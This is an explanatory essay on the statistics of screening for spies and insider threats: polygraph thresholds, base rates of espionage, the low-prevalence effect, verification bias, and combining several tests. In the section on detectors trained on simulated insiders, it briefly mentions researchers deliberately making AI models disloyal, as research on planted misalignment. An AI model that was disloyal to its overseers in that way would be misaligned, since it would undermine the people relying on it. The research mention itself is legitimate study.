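Fienberg's committee printed the rule but declined to use it for polygraph policy. Nobody had asked the committee for a formal policy analysis, and it advised against basing decisions on one, mainly because the evidence for many of the quantities was too weak. It also saw no scientific basis for putting some of the costs and benefits on a single scale. Reasonable, well-informed people may disagree about how to weigh morale at the national laboratories against a slightly better chance of catching a spy, or how much weight to give the unproven possibility that polygraph testing treats ethnic groups differently. The committee thought scientists should estimate the outcomes and leave the weighing to elected officials or their appointees.

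In another appendix, Fienberg's committee describes how analysts would compare policies such as no screening, a cheap interview without the polygraph, and various amounts of polygraph testing. For each policy, they would estimate the programme's cost and the numbers of spies left in place, false accusations and security violations. Officials could then use a table of these estimates to make the tradeoffs. A full cost-benefit analysis would also convert every estimate into dollars.

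The harm done by an undetected spy is the hardest of these to estimate. Some spies do almost no damage, while others betray agents or give away highly valuable technical secrets. Many of the 139 Americans charged with spying between 1940 and 1994 were low-level staff who needed money and naively tried to sell secrets. Of the spies caught since 1978, 38 percent were caught on their first attempt. The average harm in cases like these would be a poor guide to the rare spy who does enormous harm, and catching that spy is the main reason for screening.

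One reason to attempt the analysis anyway, according to the appendix, is that the alternatives may be worse. An agency that leaves the choice to specialists may keep a policy long after conditions have changed. Specialists also tend to put their clients ahead of society as a whole, and they can come to trust their own methods too much. Because most of the uncertainty lies in judgments, the appendix recommends varying the assumptions over a reasonable range to see whether the preferred policy changes.

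The break-even ratios can help narrow the choice of threshold. An official who cannot say whether a missed spy is 300 or 600 times as bad as a false suspicion may still be sure that the ratio is above 42, and can then rule out any threshold at least as lenient as the one that catches two spies in ten. The committee's objection still applies to the final choice, since someone has to compare damaged careers with stolen secrets. But every agency that screens uses a threshold that implies a ratio, even if no one there has considered it.

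The committee did say which way some circumstances should move the threshold. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant usually does less harm than wrongly suspecting an employee, who already has the skills and the secrets, so an agency can be more suspicious when hiring. Rejecting a nuclear physicist probably does more harm, to both the agency and the applicant, than rejecting a baggage screener. A post with access to more sensitive information justifies a more suspicious threshold, because a spy in that post could do more damage.

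An agency can also reduce the damage a missed spy does without changing the test. A commission on security at the Energy Department's laboratories, led by John Hamre, recommended changes in management and technology that would make spying harder to carry out and easier to detect by other means. If those changes worked, a friendlier threshold, which flags fewer people, would be enough under the cost rule.

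### How agencies set their thresholds

The agencies that Fienberg's committee met appeared to set different thresholds, and several seemed to prefer friendly ones. The committee, which called its evidence anecdotal, inferred the thresholds from the small share of people who failed. This method is sensible when nearly everyone is loyal, because the share of all employees who fail is then almost the same as the false-positive rate, however many of the few spies fail.

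The Defense Department reported in 2001 that it had given 8,784 counterintelligence polygraph examinations. In 290 of them, or 3 percent, people showed significant responses, provided substantive information, or both. In April 2002 the New York Times quoted the director of the FBI as saying that "less than 1 percent of the 700" staff tested after a spy case, or fewer than seven people, had results that remained unresolved and under investigation. More may have reacted at first and then satisfied the examiners in later tests, but the bureau goes on investigating only those whose results remain unresolved.

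By contrast, 16 percent of employees would fail at the committee's "suspicious" threshold. The committee calculated, for three levels of accuracy, what share of major violators a programme would catch if it failed as few people as these agencies did.

| Share of employees who fail | A = 0.90 | A = 0.80 | A = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 48 percent | 25 percent | 14 percent |
| 1 percent | 30 percent | 13 percent | 7 percent |

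Even if the polygraph were more accurate than the committee thought possible, more than half of the spies would pass in each programme. The calculation assumes that everyone in the 3 percent had a chart that crossed the threshold, but the Defense Department's count may include some people who volunteered information. If so, the threshold was more lenient than the figure suggests, and the test alone would have caught fewer spies than calculated.

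Each programme's threshold also implies how much worse a missed spy is than a false suspicion. If 1 employee in 1,000 is a spy and A is 0.90, a threshold that 3 percent of loyal employees fail is the best choice when a missed spy is about 170 times as bad as a false suspicion. For a threshold that 1 percent fail, the ratio is about 76, which seems hard to reconcile with officials' claims that a single spy could cause incalculable damage. Some defend friendly thresholds by arguing that the test deters spies and prompts confessions. Those effects might justify the programme, but they don't help to find a spy who is neither deterred nor inclined to confess.

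After the FBI case, a commission led by former FBI director William Webster recommended more polygraph screening at the bureau, but only for staff who could do the most harm. The commission claimed that this "minimizes the risk of false positives". Fienberg's committee pointed out that testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives but leaves each loyal person who takes the test just as likely to fail. Only a more accurate test or a more lenient threshold can reduce that likelihood.

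### What a pass is worth

At the friendly threshold, a pass lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 0.10 percent to 0.08 percent, so it is nearly useless. A pass multiplies the odds that an employee is a spy by (1 – s)/(1 – f), the share of spies who pass divided by the share of loyal employees who pass.

When very few loyal people fail, a pass multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by roughly the share of spies the test misses. With an A of 0.70, the Defense Department's programme would miss 86 percent of spies, so a pass would lower the chance only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,130.

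After talking with polygraph and counterintelligence officials in several agencies, including the FBI, Fienberg's committee concluded that many of them nonetheless believed that a person who passes is "cleared" of suspicion. The committee considered this belief a danger to national security, because an agency that trusts a pass may relax its other precautions. The Webster commission did not discuss spies who pass, and the Hamre commission did so only indirectly.

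Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow for nearly nine years before his arrest in 1994, and he passed two polygraph tests during that time. One case can't show how accurate the test is. If each test caught 30 percent of spies and the results were independent, about half of all spies would pass twice. Even if each test caught 80 percent, one spy in 25 would. But Ames's two passes were not proof of loyalty, because many spies could pass twice.

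The committee made a similar argument about Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent whose arrest for spying led to the tests of the 700 staff. It supposed that he had taken such tests three times during 15 years of spying. It judged that they would probably not have caught him before he had done considerable damage, and most likely never, unless their accuracy reached an A of 0.90.

The table above supports this judgment. If 1 percent of employees fail each time and the three results are independent, Hanssen's chance of failing at least once is about 66 percent for an A of 0.90, 34 percent for 0.80 and 20 percent for 0.70. These figures are probably too high, since whatever kept his reactions low in one test could do so again in the next. Even if he had failed, the bureau would still have had to pick him out from the many loyal colleagues who also failed.

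Spies also have the most reason to learn to control their reactions, and if they succeed, a pass is even weaker evidence of innocence.

### How people move the threshold themselves

An agency's staff may not apply the threshold written in its rules. Someone usually has to judge whether a chart, X-ray or file is suspicious, and experiments on visual search show that people become less willing to report a target when targets are rare.

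Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs on a noisy background. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that there was none. Psychologists call the higher miss rate for rare targets the *low-prevalence effect*.

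Trained professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found this in screeners who had just finished their training. In medicine, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily practice. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. The miss rate was 30 percent in normal work and 12 percent for the same cancers in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

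Few experiments use targets as rare as the committee's spies, because participants would have to look at thousands of pictures to see a few. An airport-security game provided that many searches. Players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. When those 30 items appeared, players spotted them 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of the gap may be because players had less practice at recognising the rarest items.

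The effect has replicated well. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists experiments that found it in searches for letters, driving hazards, baggage threats, cancers and skin lesions. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when targets were rare (1 to 30 percent of searches) and when they appeared about half the time.

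The pooled results indicate that people raised their threshold when targets were rare, demanding much more evidence before saying that one was there. The shift was 1.8 standard deviations on the scale used to combine the studies. People's ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. The data did not show a smaller shift for professionals than for novices. Studies of baggage screening show the same pattern, with fewer targets found and fewer false alarms when threats are rare, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

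Under the cost rule, this behaviour is partly reasonable. If both mistakes are equally bad, people should demand a likelihood ratio 99 times as high when the base rate falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. But at an airport or a hospital, missing the rare target is much worse than a false alarm, and the staff appear to respond to the rarity without fully allowing for that difference.

The people looking for tools went from missing 7 percent to missing 30 percent, which in the equal-variance model is a threshold shift of about 0.95 standard deviations. If polygraph examiners shifted their threshold by the same amount, an agency that had set it to catch 80 percent of its spies would catch about 46 percent, without having changed its rules.

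Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) that many misses are hasty answers that people correct if they can. Wolfe's group replied in 2009 that people still often miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Dewis, Hout and colleagues tested 60 people with targets in 10 or 50 percent of searches, and in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) they attributed the misses mainly to wandering attention. People who answer "nothing there" when their minds have wandered will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, which could look very much like a stricter threshold.

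The pooled estimate may also be too large. Caruso and colleagues found bigger shifts in smaller studies, which can happen when disappointing results go unpublished, though they thought differences between the experiments were a likelier explanation. They could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the others did not report enough data. In most of the experiments they pooled, targets appeared in 2 to 5 percent of searches, which still made them far more common than spies.

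It is harder to say whether polygraph examiners behave the same way. An examiner reading a chart is judging one person, and in some tasks of that kind people move their threshold in the opposite direction. When people sort items into categories without feedback, they often widen a category as its members become rare. An examiner who rarely saw a spy might likewise start to find smaller reactions suspicious.

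Feedback seems to determine which way people shift their threshold. In the pooled search experiments, the shift towards missing targets was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, they mostly learn that there was nothing there. In one study of matching faces, a task much like checking identity documents, people missed more of the rare mismatches only if they got feedback.

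Polygraph examiners probably get that sort of feedback. According to Fienberg's committee, the Energy Department's follow-up investigations almost always cleared people who had failed, unless they confessed. An examiner who keeps hearing that the people he failed were loyal has good reason to fail fewer people. But no one appears to have tested whether examiners do this.

Researchers have found ways to move people's thresholds back. In one method, people do a short run of searches in which targets are common and learn after each one whether they were right. They then stay more willing to report targets when targets become rare again. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) describes the effect as stubborn and tries mixing in extra searches that contain known targets. This is harder for an agency looking for spies than for an airport, which can add pictures of guns to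 its queue at any time, because the agency has very few recordings of real spies to mix in with its charts.

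## How rare betrayal is, and how well tests for it can be checked

To work out how many of the people who fail a test are spies, an agency needs the base rate, which it cannot observe. It can count the spies it has caught, but screening is meant to find the ones it hasn't. Fienberg's committee wrote that nobody ever knows the actual base rate in any kind of screening. The committee gave only a rough upper bound, saying that major security threats almost certainly make up far less than 1 percent of staff in the national security agencies. Its example of 10 spies among 10,000 employees was hypothetical.

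### Known spies

Taylor and Snow (1997), in *Cold War Spies*, used public information to list 139 Americans whom the government had officially charged with spying. They say the cases run through 1996, but Fienberg's committee dates them to 1940–1994. Because the list includes only people who were charged, it leaves out several early spies whose cases the government considered too sensitive to prosecute, such as William Weisband of the National Security Agency. Taylor and Snow estimated that fewer than 1 in 100,000 people with access to classified information (0.001 percent) ever commit treason. For 139 spies to be below that rate, more than 13.9 million people must have had access at some point.

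The Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center keeps a longer list of American spies. It counted 117 in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, counted 209 up to 2015. The list includes people who defected, died or bargained for a lesser charge before any conviction, as long as the evidence of spying is clear. Some of the 36 people added after 2008 had spied decades earlier and had only just come to light, so the count for any past period can still rise. Herbig writes that there are undoubtedly more cases that the government has not made public or has not uncovered.

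The spies on these lists may also differ from the spies who aren't on them. Taylor and Snow were amazed at how careless many of the spies they studied had been. Since 1976, at least 16 had telephoned or walked into the Soviet embassy to offer secrets, and FBI agents posing as buyers met and arrested them. Another threw classified papers over the embassy wall with a note asking for money, and the Soviets called the fire department because they thought the package was a bomb. Taylor and Snow worried that a spy who avoided such blunders would be very hard to catch, and nobody knows how many such spies there have been.

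### A range of base rates

A test can find only people who are already spying when they take it. The figure an agency needs is therefore the share of its staff who are spies at any one time, which is different from the share who ever become spies. Herbig's data give a rough estimate for everyone with a security clearance, on four assumptions:

- Four million people hold a clearance at any time. This is a round number close to the government's own counts in the late 2010s, applied to every period.
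- Everyone on the list held one. This makes the base rate too high, because Herbig found that a growing share of recent offenders did not.
- Each spied for five years. Ames lasted nearly nine, but the FBI caught many others at their first attempt.
- For each known spy, there were ten whom nobody ever caught and who also spied for five years. Fienberg's committee considered a similar allowance, a total of ten times the reported cases.

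| When the spying began | Known spies | New known spies per year | Base rate, known spies only | Base rate with ten undetected spies for each known one | Loyal people who fail for each spy who does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 2.1 | 1 in 390,000 | 1 in 35,000 | 7,100 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 7.4 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 9,800 | 2,000 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 2.6 | 1 in 310,000 | 1 in 28,000 | 5,600 |

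The last column uses the higher of the two base rates and the committee's hypothetical test, with an A of 0.90 and the suspicious threshold.

Even in the 1980s, the base rate comes to only about a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 in the committee's example. Reaching 1 in 1,000 would require more than 100 undetected spies for each known one in the 1980s, and about 300 for each known one since. The five-year assumption is probably the weakest, because an uncaught spy could continue for a whole career. If undetected spies stayed active for 20 years, the base rate for the 1980s would be about 1 in 2,600.

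At a base rate of 1 in 28,000, an agency of 10,000 people has about a 70 percent chance of employing no spies. Screening at the suspicious threshold would still fail about 1,600 of them. Investigators could spend years on those cases without finding a spy, and they would not know whether they had missed one or there had never been one.

The jump in the 1980s may partly reflect better detection. In 1978 Congress created a special court that could approve wiretaps in intelligence cases without revealing secrets in public. The court approved an average of 530 wiretaps a year between 1980 and 1994, while attorneys general had approved about 177 a year between 1965 and 1974. Taylor and Snow credit the new law with much of the rise in arrests. Of the spies detected between 1945 and 1977, 23 percent were caught on their first attempt, and the share later rose to 38 percent. If the authorities were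 catching a larger share of spies, an estimate of ten undetected spies for each known one is too high for the 1980s or too low for the decades before.

An average over four million people also hides differences between agencies, since foreign governments want some secrets more than others. Fienberg's committee noted that the FBI had caught one major spy, Hanssen, among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. But if the bureau had about 14,000 agents while he was spying, the rate during that period was 1 in 14,000, about seven times the historical rate. Taylor and Snow's list includes another FBI agent, Richard Miller, who was arrested for spying in 1984. Including him doubles the historical rate, so the rate also depends on who counts as a "major" spy.

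The base rate is lower still among job applicants. *Combating the Insider Threat at the FBI*, a set of slides by Reidy, the bureau's information security chief, reports that only about 5 percent of 65 espionage cases involved people who had joined with bad intentions. The rest turned later. If 1 employee in 10,000 eventually spied, only about 1 new recruit in 200,000 would have bad intentions when tested.

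### What counts as betrayal

The definition of betrayal can change the base rate more than any of these assumptions. The center's list now covers five offences: classic espionage (passing national security information to a foreign government), leaks, acting as an agent of a foreign government, breaking export controls and stealing trade secrets. About 95 percent of the people on the list who began offending before 1990 committed classic espionage, compared with 78 percent of those who began later. Counting only classic spies would cut the estimate for 1990–2015 by about a fifth.

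Prosecutors' choices affect the count too. Since 2001 they have charged twice as many people with acting as foreign agents as in any earlier decade. Herbig suggests this may be because the espionage laws require stronger proof of intent.

Leaking to the press is much more common than spying. Taylor and Snow call it "virtually a national pastime in Washington" and say that hardly a week passes without a leak. The few leakers who end up in court must be a small fraction of the total, so convictions are a poor guide to how many leakers an agency employs.

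Careless disclosure is more common still. Based on admissions in the Energy Department's screening programme, the base rate for minor infractions is 4 percent or more. At that rate, the committee's test would fail fewer than five innocent people for each offender at the suspicious threshold, compared with thousands for each spy.

### Why nobody knows how many spies pass

An agency also needs to know the test's sensitivity, which it could measure only by testing many people it already knew to be spies. It needs the test because it doesn't know who its spies are, so researchers have mostly asked volunteers to commit a pretend crime and lie about it.

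Fienberg's committee collected 52 sets of results from laboratory studies of this kind, covering 3,099 examinations. The median A was 0.86, but when about 10 percent of truthful people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43 to 100 percent across studies. With 1 spy per 1,000 employees, about 230 loyal people would fail for each spy caught if 43 percent of spies failed, and about 100 if all of them did. The results also don't show whether most spies would pass or fail.

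The volunteers were mainly students, military trainees and other people who were easy to recruit, and they had little to lose if they failed the test. Real spies have more to lose, which might make them react more strongly and so be easier to catch. But fear of failing might also make loyal employees react like spies. The committee found the evidence too weak to say which effect is larger. It expected lower accuracy in practice, both because screening uses vaguer questions and because medical tests seldom do as well in general use as in their first trials.

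Studies of real criminal cases avoid the pretence but introduce a different error. Suppose that 100 guilty people take a polygraph test and 50 fail. Investigators question only those 50, and 30 confess. New evidence later exposes one of the 50 who passed. A researcher who searches the files for confirmed cases will find 31 guilty people, 30 of whom failed, and will calculate a sensitivity of 97 percent, when the true figure is 50 percent. Doctors call this *verification bias*, and it arises whenever a test result influences which cases anyone checks. The committee's seven sets of results from real cases had a median A of 0.89, slightly higher than in the laboratory, and the committee thought both figures were probably too high.

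Screening for spies is especially prone to this error because agencies rarely investigate employees who pass. The files can also be wrong about people who fail. In several experiments that imitated screening, examiners could tell that a person was lying but could not reliably tell which answer was the lie. An examiner might therefore press a spy about the wrong question, hear about a minor lapse and close the case. The agency would then record a correctly flagged spy as a false alarm.

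Some of the studies that imitated screening had flaws that made false alarms look rarer than they were. In three experiments by the Defense Department's polygraph institute, the researchers told the people playing spies to confess as soon as an examiner confronted them. When truthful people failed, examiners questioned them further, partly to look for other explanations for their reactions, and the researchers removed some of these people from the study. Nobody looked for similar reasons to remove the people caught lying. In one of the experiments, the reported failure rates were 85 percent for deceptive people and 22 percent for truthful people. The rate for truthful people would have been higher if the researchers had kept everyone in the study.

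The committee found only one study of real screening, which covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The study did not meet the committee's minimum standards, and its result corresponds to an A of 0.81. The examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use. Researchers can check answers about convictions and bankruptcies against public records, but no such records exist for undetected spying.

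### The rule of three

The false-positive rate is much easier to measure than sensitivity. Because nearly every employee is loyal, an agency can test its ordinary staff and count almost every failure as a false alarm. The lower the rate it wants to confirm, the more people it has to test.

Suppose a test wrongly fails a fraction f of loyal people. The chance that none of n loyal people fails is (1 – f)^n, which is close to e^(–fn) when f is small. That chance is 5 percent when fn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. So if none of n loyal people fails, we can be 95 percent confident that the false-positive rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

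To support a claim that a test meets the 0.08 percent standard, at which half of those who fail would be spies, a researcher would need 3,750 loyal people (3/0.0008) to take it without a failure. If one failed, the study would need about 5,900 people. Testing 375 people ten times each would not be enough, because someone who reacts strongly to questions about spying may do so every time.

That figure assumes 1 spy per 1,000 employees, and it grows as spies become rarer. If 80 percent of spies fail the test, the number of clean results needed is about 3.75 times the number of employees per spy, so a base rate of 1 in 28,000 would require 105,000. The median laboratory study in the committee's collection had 48 participants. If half of them were truthful and all of those passed, the study would show only that the false-positive rate was probably below about 12 percent.

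The same reasoning applies to missed spies. If an agency somehow tested ten confirmed spies and all ten failed, it could be 95 percent confident only that the test missed fewer than about 26 percent of spies. (With so few people, the exact calculation gives a somewhat lower figure than 3/n.)

An agency can't make up for this by testing a random sample of its staff, because the sample may include few or no spies. *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools*, by Greitzer and Ferryman, gives the example of an organisation of 100,000 people in which 0.01 percent are malicious insiders, meaning people who use their authorised access to do harm. A random sample of 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them. Greitzer and Ferryman advise testing at least half of the organisation, but even that leaves a 12 percent chance of including two or fewer malicious insiders.

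### The FBI's attempt to predict betrayal

After the Hanssen case, the FBI spent more than a decade developing ways to find malicious insiders from their records and behaviour. For a time it tried to predict which employees would betray the bureau, but Dark Reading's *5 Lessons From The FBI Insider Threat Program* (2013) reports that the resulting system was "statistically worse than random".

If the system had been reliably worse than chance, the bureau could have improved it by reversing its answers. More likely, the system was no better than chance and happened to score below chance on a small number of cases. Reidy's slides say that predicting rare events such as insider betrayal "may not be possible".

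Kate Randal, the FBI's lead researcher on the problem, blamed bad science. Much of the research had looked only at data from known offenders. Greitzer and Ferryman, for example, cite a study in which nine out of ten insiders had been through a serious employment crisis before they attacked. That is an estimate of sensitivity, and it is of little use without the share of loyal employees who go through such a crisis. When the FBI compared known offenders with employees it assumed to be loyal, some signs of disgruntlement did not distinguish the two groups as it had expected. Stress from a divorce, trouble working in a team and a habit of retaliation were better indicators.

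The bureau then turned to monitoring how people used its computers. Reidy's team compared a test group of 65 espionage cases and more than 200 "non-model employees" with all other users. On average, the two groups moved similar amounts of data out of the system by printing, copying to USB drives and other routes. But less than 2 percent of users accounted for over 80 percent of the data, so the averages were a poor guide. The team then looked for unusual volumes of data from individual users. Within 90 days, 21 percent of the test group had more than one such anomaly, compared with 12 percent of everyone else.

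This kind of monitoring is a very weak screening test, although Reidy considered it far more effective than prediction. Its likelihood ratio is 0.21/0.12, or 1.75. In an agency with 10 spies among 10,000 employees, it would flag about 2 spies and 1,200 loyal people. At the friendly threshold, the committee's hypothetical polygraph would also flag 2 spies, but only 39 loyal people. The comparison is rough because Reidy's 21 percent covers the whole test group, and the figure for spies alone may differ.

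### Detectors trained on simulated insiders

Software that learns from examples to recognise malicious insiders needs many more examples than the known cases provide. Researchers therefore often simulate an organisation's computer logs and add invented insiders, much as others now deliberately make AI models disloyal.

Researchers can calculate a detector's error rates by planting cases, but planted cases may differ from real ones. Greitzer and Ferryman, for example, took the emails of 167 people and added writing by six notorious figures, including Ames, the American Revolutionary War traitor Benedict Arnold and the Russian agent Anna Chapman. They then used a program that scored personality from word choice. These six people had the highest neuroticism scores. But the program may have been separating office email from other kinds of writing, some of it two centuries old. The average employee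 had written about 31,000 words, while Chapman's sample had 82. Greitzer and Ferryman acknowledge such differences and present the exercise as a demonstration of the method.

A detector can also be checked against expert opinion. In one such check, ten experts rated the risk in 24 invented scenarios. A statistical model explained 60 percent of the variation in their ratings, compared with 26 percent for a simple count of warning signs. The model's ratings matched the experts' fairly well, but experts can be wrong about which signs matter, as the FBI found with disgruntlement.

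Base rates also cause a problem when developers report a detector's accuracy. Malicious actions can make up less than 0.02 percent of the activity in the logs, so developers often balance the training data by discarding ordinary records or repeating malicious ones. This can help the software learn, but if the test data are balanced too, the detector's positive predictive value (the share of flagged actions that are malicious) will be far higher than it would be in use. Suppose that half of the actions in the test data are malicious and the positive predictive value is 95 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 19, meaning the detector is 19 times as likely to flag a malicious action as an ordinary one. In logs where 0.02 percent of actions are malicious, the same detector would raise about 260 false alarms for each malicious action it caught, even if real insiders behaved exactly like the simulated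 ones.

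## Combining several tests

No single loyalty test is nearly as accurate as an agency would need, so an agency might give its employees several. In an appendix that borrows from medical diagnosis, Fienberg's committee describes two simple ways to combine them. In *serial testing*, only people who fail the first test take the second, and the agency flags only those who fail every test. In *parallel testing*, everyone takes every test, and the agency flags anyone who fails at least one.

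Polygraph screening is closer to serial testing, because agencies don't normally investigate people who pass. At least one agency also follows a failed polygraph with a second polygraph of a somewhat different type.

### Tests in series

The agency has 10 spies among 10,000 employees, and 80 percent of spies and 16 percent of loyal people fail the committee's test at its suspicious threshold. The first test leaves a list of 8 spies and 1,598 loyal people. The agency gives those 1,606 people a second test of the same accuracy, and on average 6.4 of the spies and about 256 of the loyal people fail again. A third test leaves about 5 spies and 41 loyal people.

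Each test multiplies both rates, so for tests 1, 2 and so on,

sensitivity of the series = s₁ × s₂ × …

false-positive rate of the series = f₁ × f₂ × …

Both rates fall with every test, but the false-positive rate falls much faster because it starts lower. These rules hold only if the tests are *independent*, meaning that a loyal person who fails the first test is no more likely than other loyal people to fail the second, and likewise for spies.

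A single test at the committee's friendly threshold flags 39 loyal people and 2 spies. Three tests in series at the suspicious threshold flag almost the same number of loyal people but about 5 spies, because three independent tests provide more information than one.

Testing in series is also cheaper because it takes fewer tests. The agency gives 10,000 first tests, 1,606 second tests and about 262 third tests, fewer than 12,000 in all, while giving everyone all three would take 30,000. The order of the tests doesn't affect the products, but it does affect the cost. If the second test were a full background investigation, putting it first would mean 10,000 investigations instead of 1,606. Doctors usually start with cheap, harmless tests for the same reason.

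A series of tests misses any spy who passes even one of them. Two of the ten spies here pass the first test, so the later tests cannot catch them. A series can therefore never catch a larger share of spies than its least sensitive test would catch alone.

### Tests in parallel

In parallel testing, a person has to pass every test to avoid being flagged, so the agency multiplies the rates of passing:

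share of spies missed = (1 – s₁) × (1 – s₂) × …

share of loyal people who pass = (1 – f₁) × (1 – f₂) × …

If the agency flags anyone who fails either of two tests, it catches 9.6 of its 10 spies on average, because a spy passes both only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But only about 71 percent of loyal people pass both (0.84 × 0.84), so the agency also flags about 2,940 loyal people.

| Independent tests | Spies flagged | Loyal people flagged | Loyal people per spy |
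|---|---|---|---|
| One | 8 | 1,598 | 200 |
| Two in series | 6.4 | 256 | 40 |
| Three in series | 5.1 | 41 | 8 |
| Two in parallel | 9.6 | 2,941 | 306 |
| Three in parallel | 9.9 | 4,069 | 410 |

Parallel testing is more useful for clearing people than for accusing them. About 1 in 4,200 employees who pass one test is a spy, compared with about 1 in 17,600 who pass two. Fienberg's committee noted that a polygraph too weak to be useful alone might therefore still make an agency more confident in someone whose background check and psychological tests were also clean. But to limit false positives, the agency might have to set the polygraph's threshold so that fewer people fail, and it would then miss more spies.

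### How many fails in a row are enough

By Bayes' rule, each independent fail multiplies the odds that a person is a spy by 5. The odds start at 1 to 999. After four fails they are 625 to 999, so the person is still probably loyal. After five they are 3,125 to 999, or about 3 to 1, so the person is probably a spy. But a spy fails five times in a row only 33 percent of the time (0.8⁵). If the base rate were 1 in 28,000, a person would have to fail seven times before spying became more likely than not, and only about one spy in five would fail all seven.

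Counting passes and fails throws away information, because someone just above the threshold counts the same as someone far above it. An agency that gave everyone all five tests and averaged the scores would do much better. Random errors partly cancel in an average, so in the equal-variance model, five independent tests multiply the distance between the mean scores of spies and loyal people by √5, from 1.81 standard deviations to about 4.05. The agency could then catch 8 of its 10 spies while flagging only about 7 loyal people. Flagging only people who failed all five tests would catch about 3 spies and flag 1 loyal person.

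In practice, the agency would have to decide how much weight to give each kind of evidence. A statistical method learns this from examples of people whose loyalty the researchers already know, and the number of examples it needs grows very quickly as kinds of evidence are added. If each of the polygraph's four channels gets one of seven scores, from –3 to +3, there are 2,401 possible combinations (7⁴), and estimating how often spies produce each one would take far more than 2,401 spies. The longest public list of American spies since 1947 has 209 people on it, and few of them can have left usable polygraph charts.

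Statisticians get around this by assuming, for example, that the channels are independent or that scores follow a bell curve. Even so, according to the appendix, medical studies of this kind typically use at least several hundred patients in each group, and a rule looks more accurate on the cases used to develop it than on new ones.

Agencies appear to rely on judgment instead. Fienberg's committee repeatedly asked the Energy Department for its manual on combining polygraph results with other information. The department first said the manual was for official use only, and later that it was unfinished. The committee found no written standard at any other agency, and no study of whether adding a polygraph to background checks, interviews and psychological tests made the overall judgment more accurate.

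### When the same people fail again

All of these figures depend on the assumption that the tests are independent, which is doubtful when an agency tests the same person twice in a similar way. An employee who fails because questions about spying frighten him will probably be frightened again the next time, when he also knows that he has failed once.

Suppose 60 percent of the loyal people who fail the first test also fail the second. The second test then leaves about 960 loyal people on the list, instead of 256. If spies still fail the two tests independently, 6.4 of them remain, so there are 150 loyal people for each spy. Failing the second test multiplies the odds of being a spy by only 0.80/0.60, or 1.33, instead of 5. An independent test with an A between 0.6 and 0.7 would do about as well, even though the second test has an A of 0.90 on its own.

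Spies' results may be related too. A spy whose reactions gave him away once might well give himself away again, which would keep more spies on the list. But even if all 8 failed again, the list would still have 120 loyal people for each spy.

Further tests may not help much, depending on why loyal people fail more than once. One possibility is that some loyal people always fail and the rest fail at random. This would match the figures above if about 906 loyal employees always failed and each of the others had a 7.6 percent chance of failing any given test. A third test would then reduce the number of loyal people on the list from about 960 to 910, and further tests would never bring it below 906.

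In parallel testing, the same overlap reduces the number of loyal people flagged from about 2,940 to 2,240, because the two tests often flag the same people. Overlap among the spies is a disadvantage, because a spy who has learned to control his reactions may pass both tests. The second test then catches fewer of the spies the first one missed.

Having several examiners read each chart runs into a similar problem. Fienberg's committee pointed out that averaging independent readings improves accuracy because the examiners' personal quirks tend to cancel out. Examiners who see earlier verdicts will agree more often, but the final verdict will probably be less accurate. Even independent readers can correct only one another's mistakes, so if fear made a loyal employee's heart race, every examiner would see the same misleading response on the chart.

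A second test therefore needs to fail for different reasons than the first. A check of bank records, for example, doesn't depend on how nervous someone is. But it may wrongly flag innocent people, such as those who have inherited money, and it misses spies who are unpaid or who hide their payments well.

### Narrowing the population first

An agency can also use a second source of information before the polygraph, to test fewer people. Suppose it can pick out 1,000 employees who include 8 of the 10 spies. The base rate in this group is 0.8 percent, eight times the rate in the whole agency. If all 1,000 take the committee's test, 6.4 spies and about 159 loyal people fail. That is about 25 loyal people per spy, compared with 200 when the agency tests everyone.

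This is serial testing with the selection as the first test. It catches 6.4 spies, as two polygraphs in series do, but flags fewer loyal people because the selection in this example is more accurate than the polygraph. The selection picks out 80 percent of the spies and 9.9 percent of the loyal employees (992 of 9,990), so being selected multiplies the odds that someone is a spy by about 8. In the equal-variance model, a test would need an A of about 0.93 to do this, and a test that accurate would already solve much of the agency's problem.

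Agencies more often narrow the group by access to secrets, as the Webster commission proposed for the FBI. Access determines how much damage a person could do, but it may be only weakly related to disloyalty. If spies were no more common among people with the most access, the polygraph would still flag 200 loyal people for each spy it caught. The base rate in this group is probably higher than average, but nobody knows by how much.

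Fienberg's committee thought the prospects were better in what it called *focused screening*, where there is no known offence but the examiner can ask about something specific. Its main example was the hundreds of detainees American forces captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, a sizable share of whom may have belonged to Al Qaeda. The committee expected base rates in focused screening to fall between those of employee screening and the 10 percent or more typical of criminal investigations.

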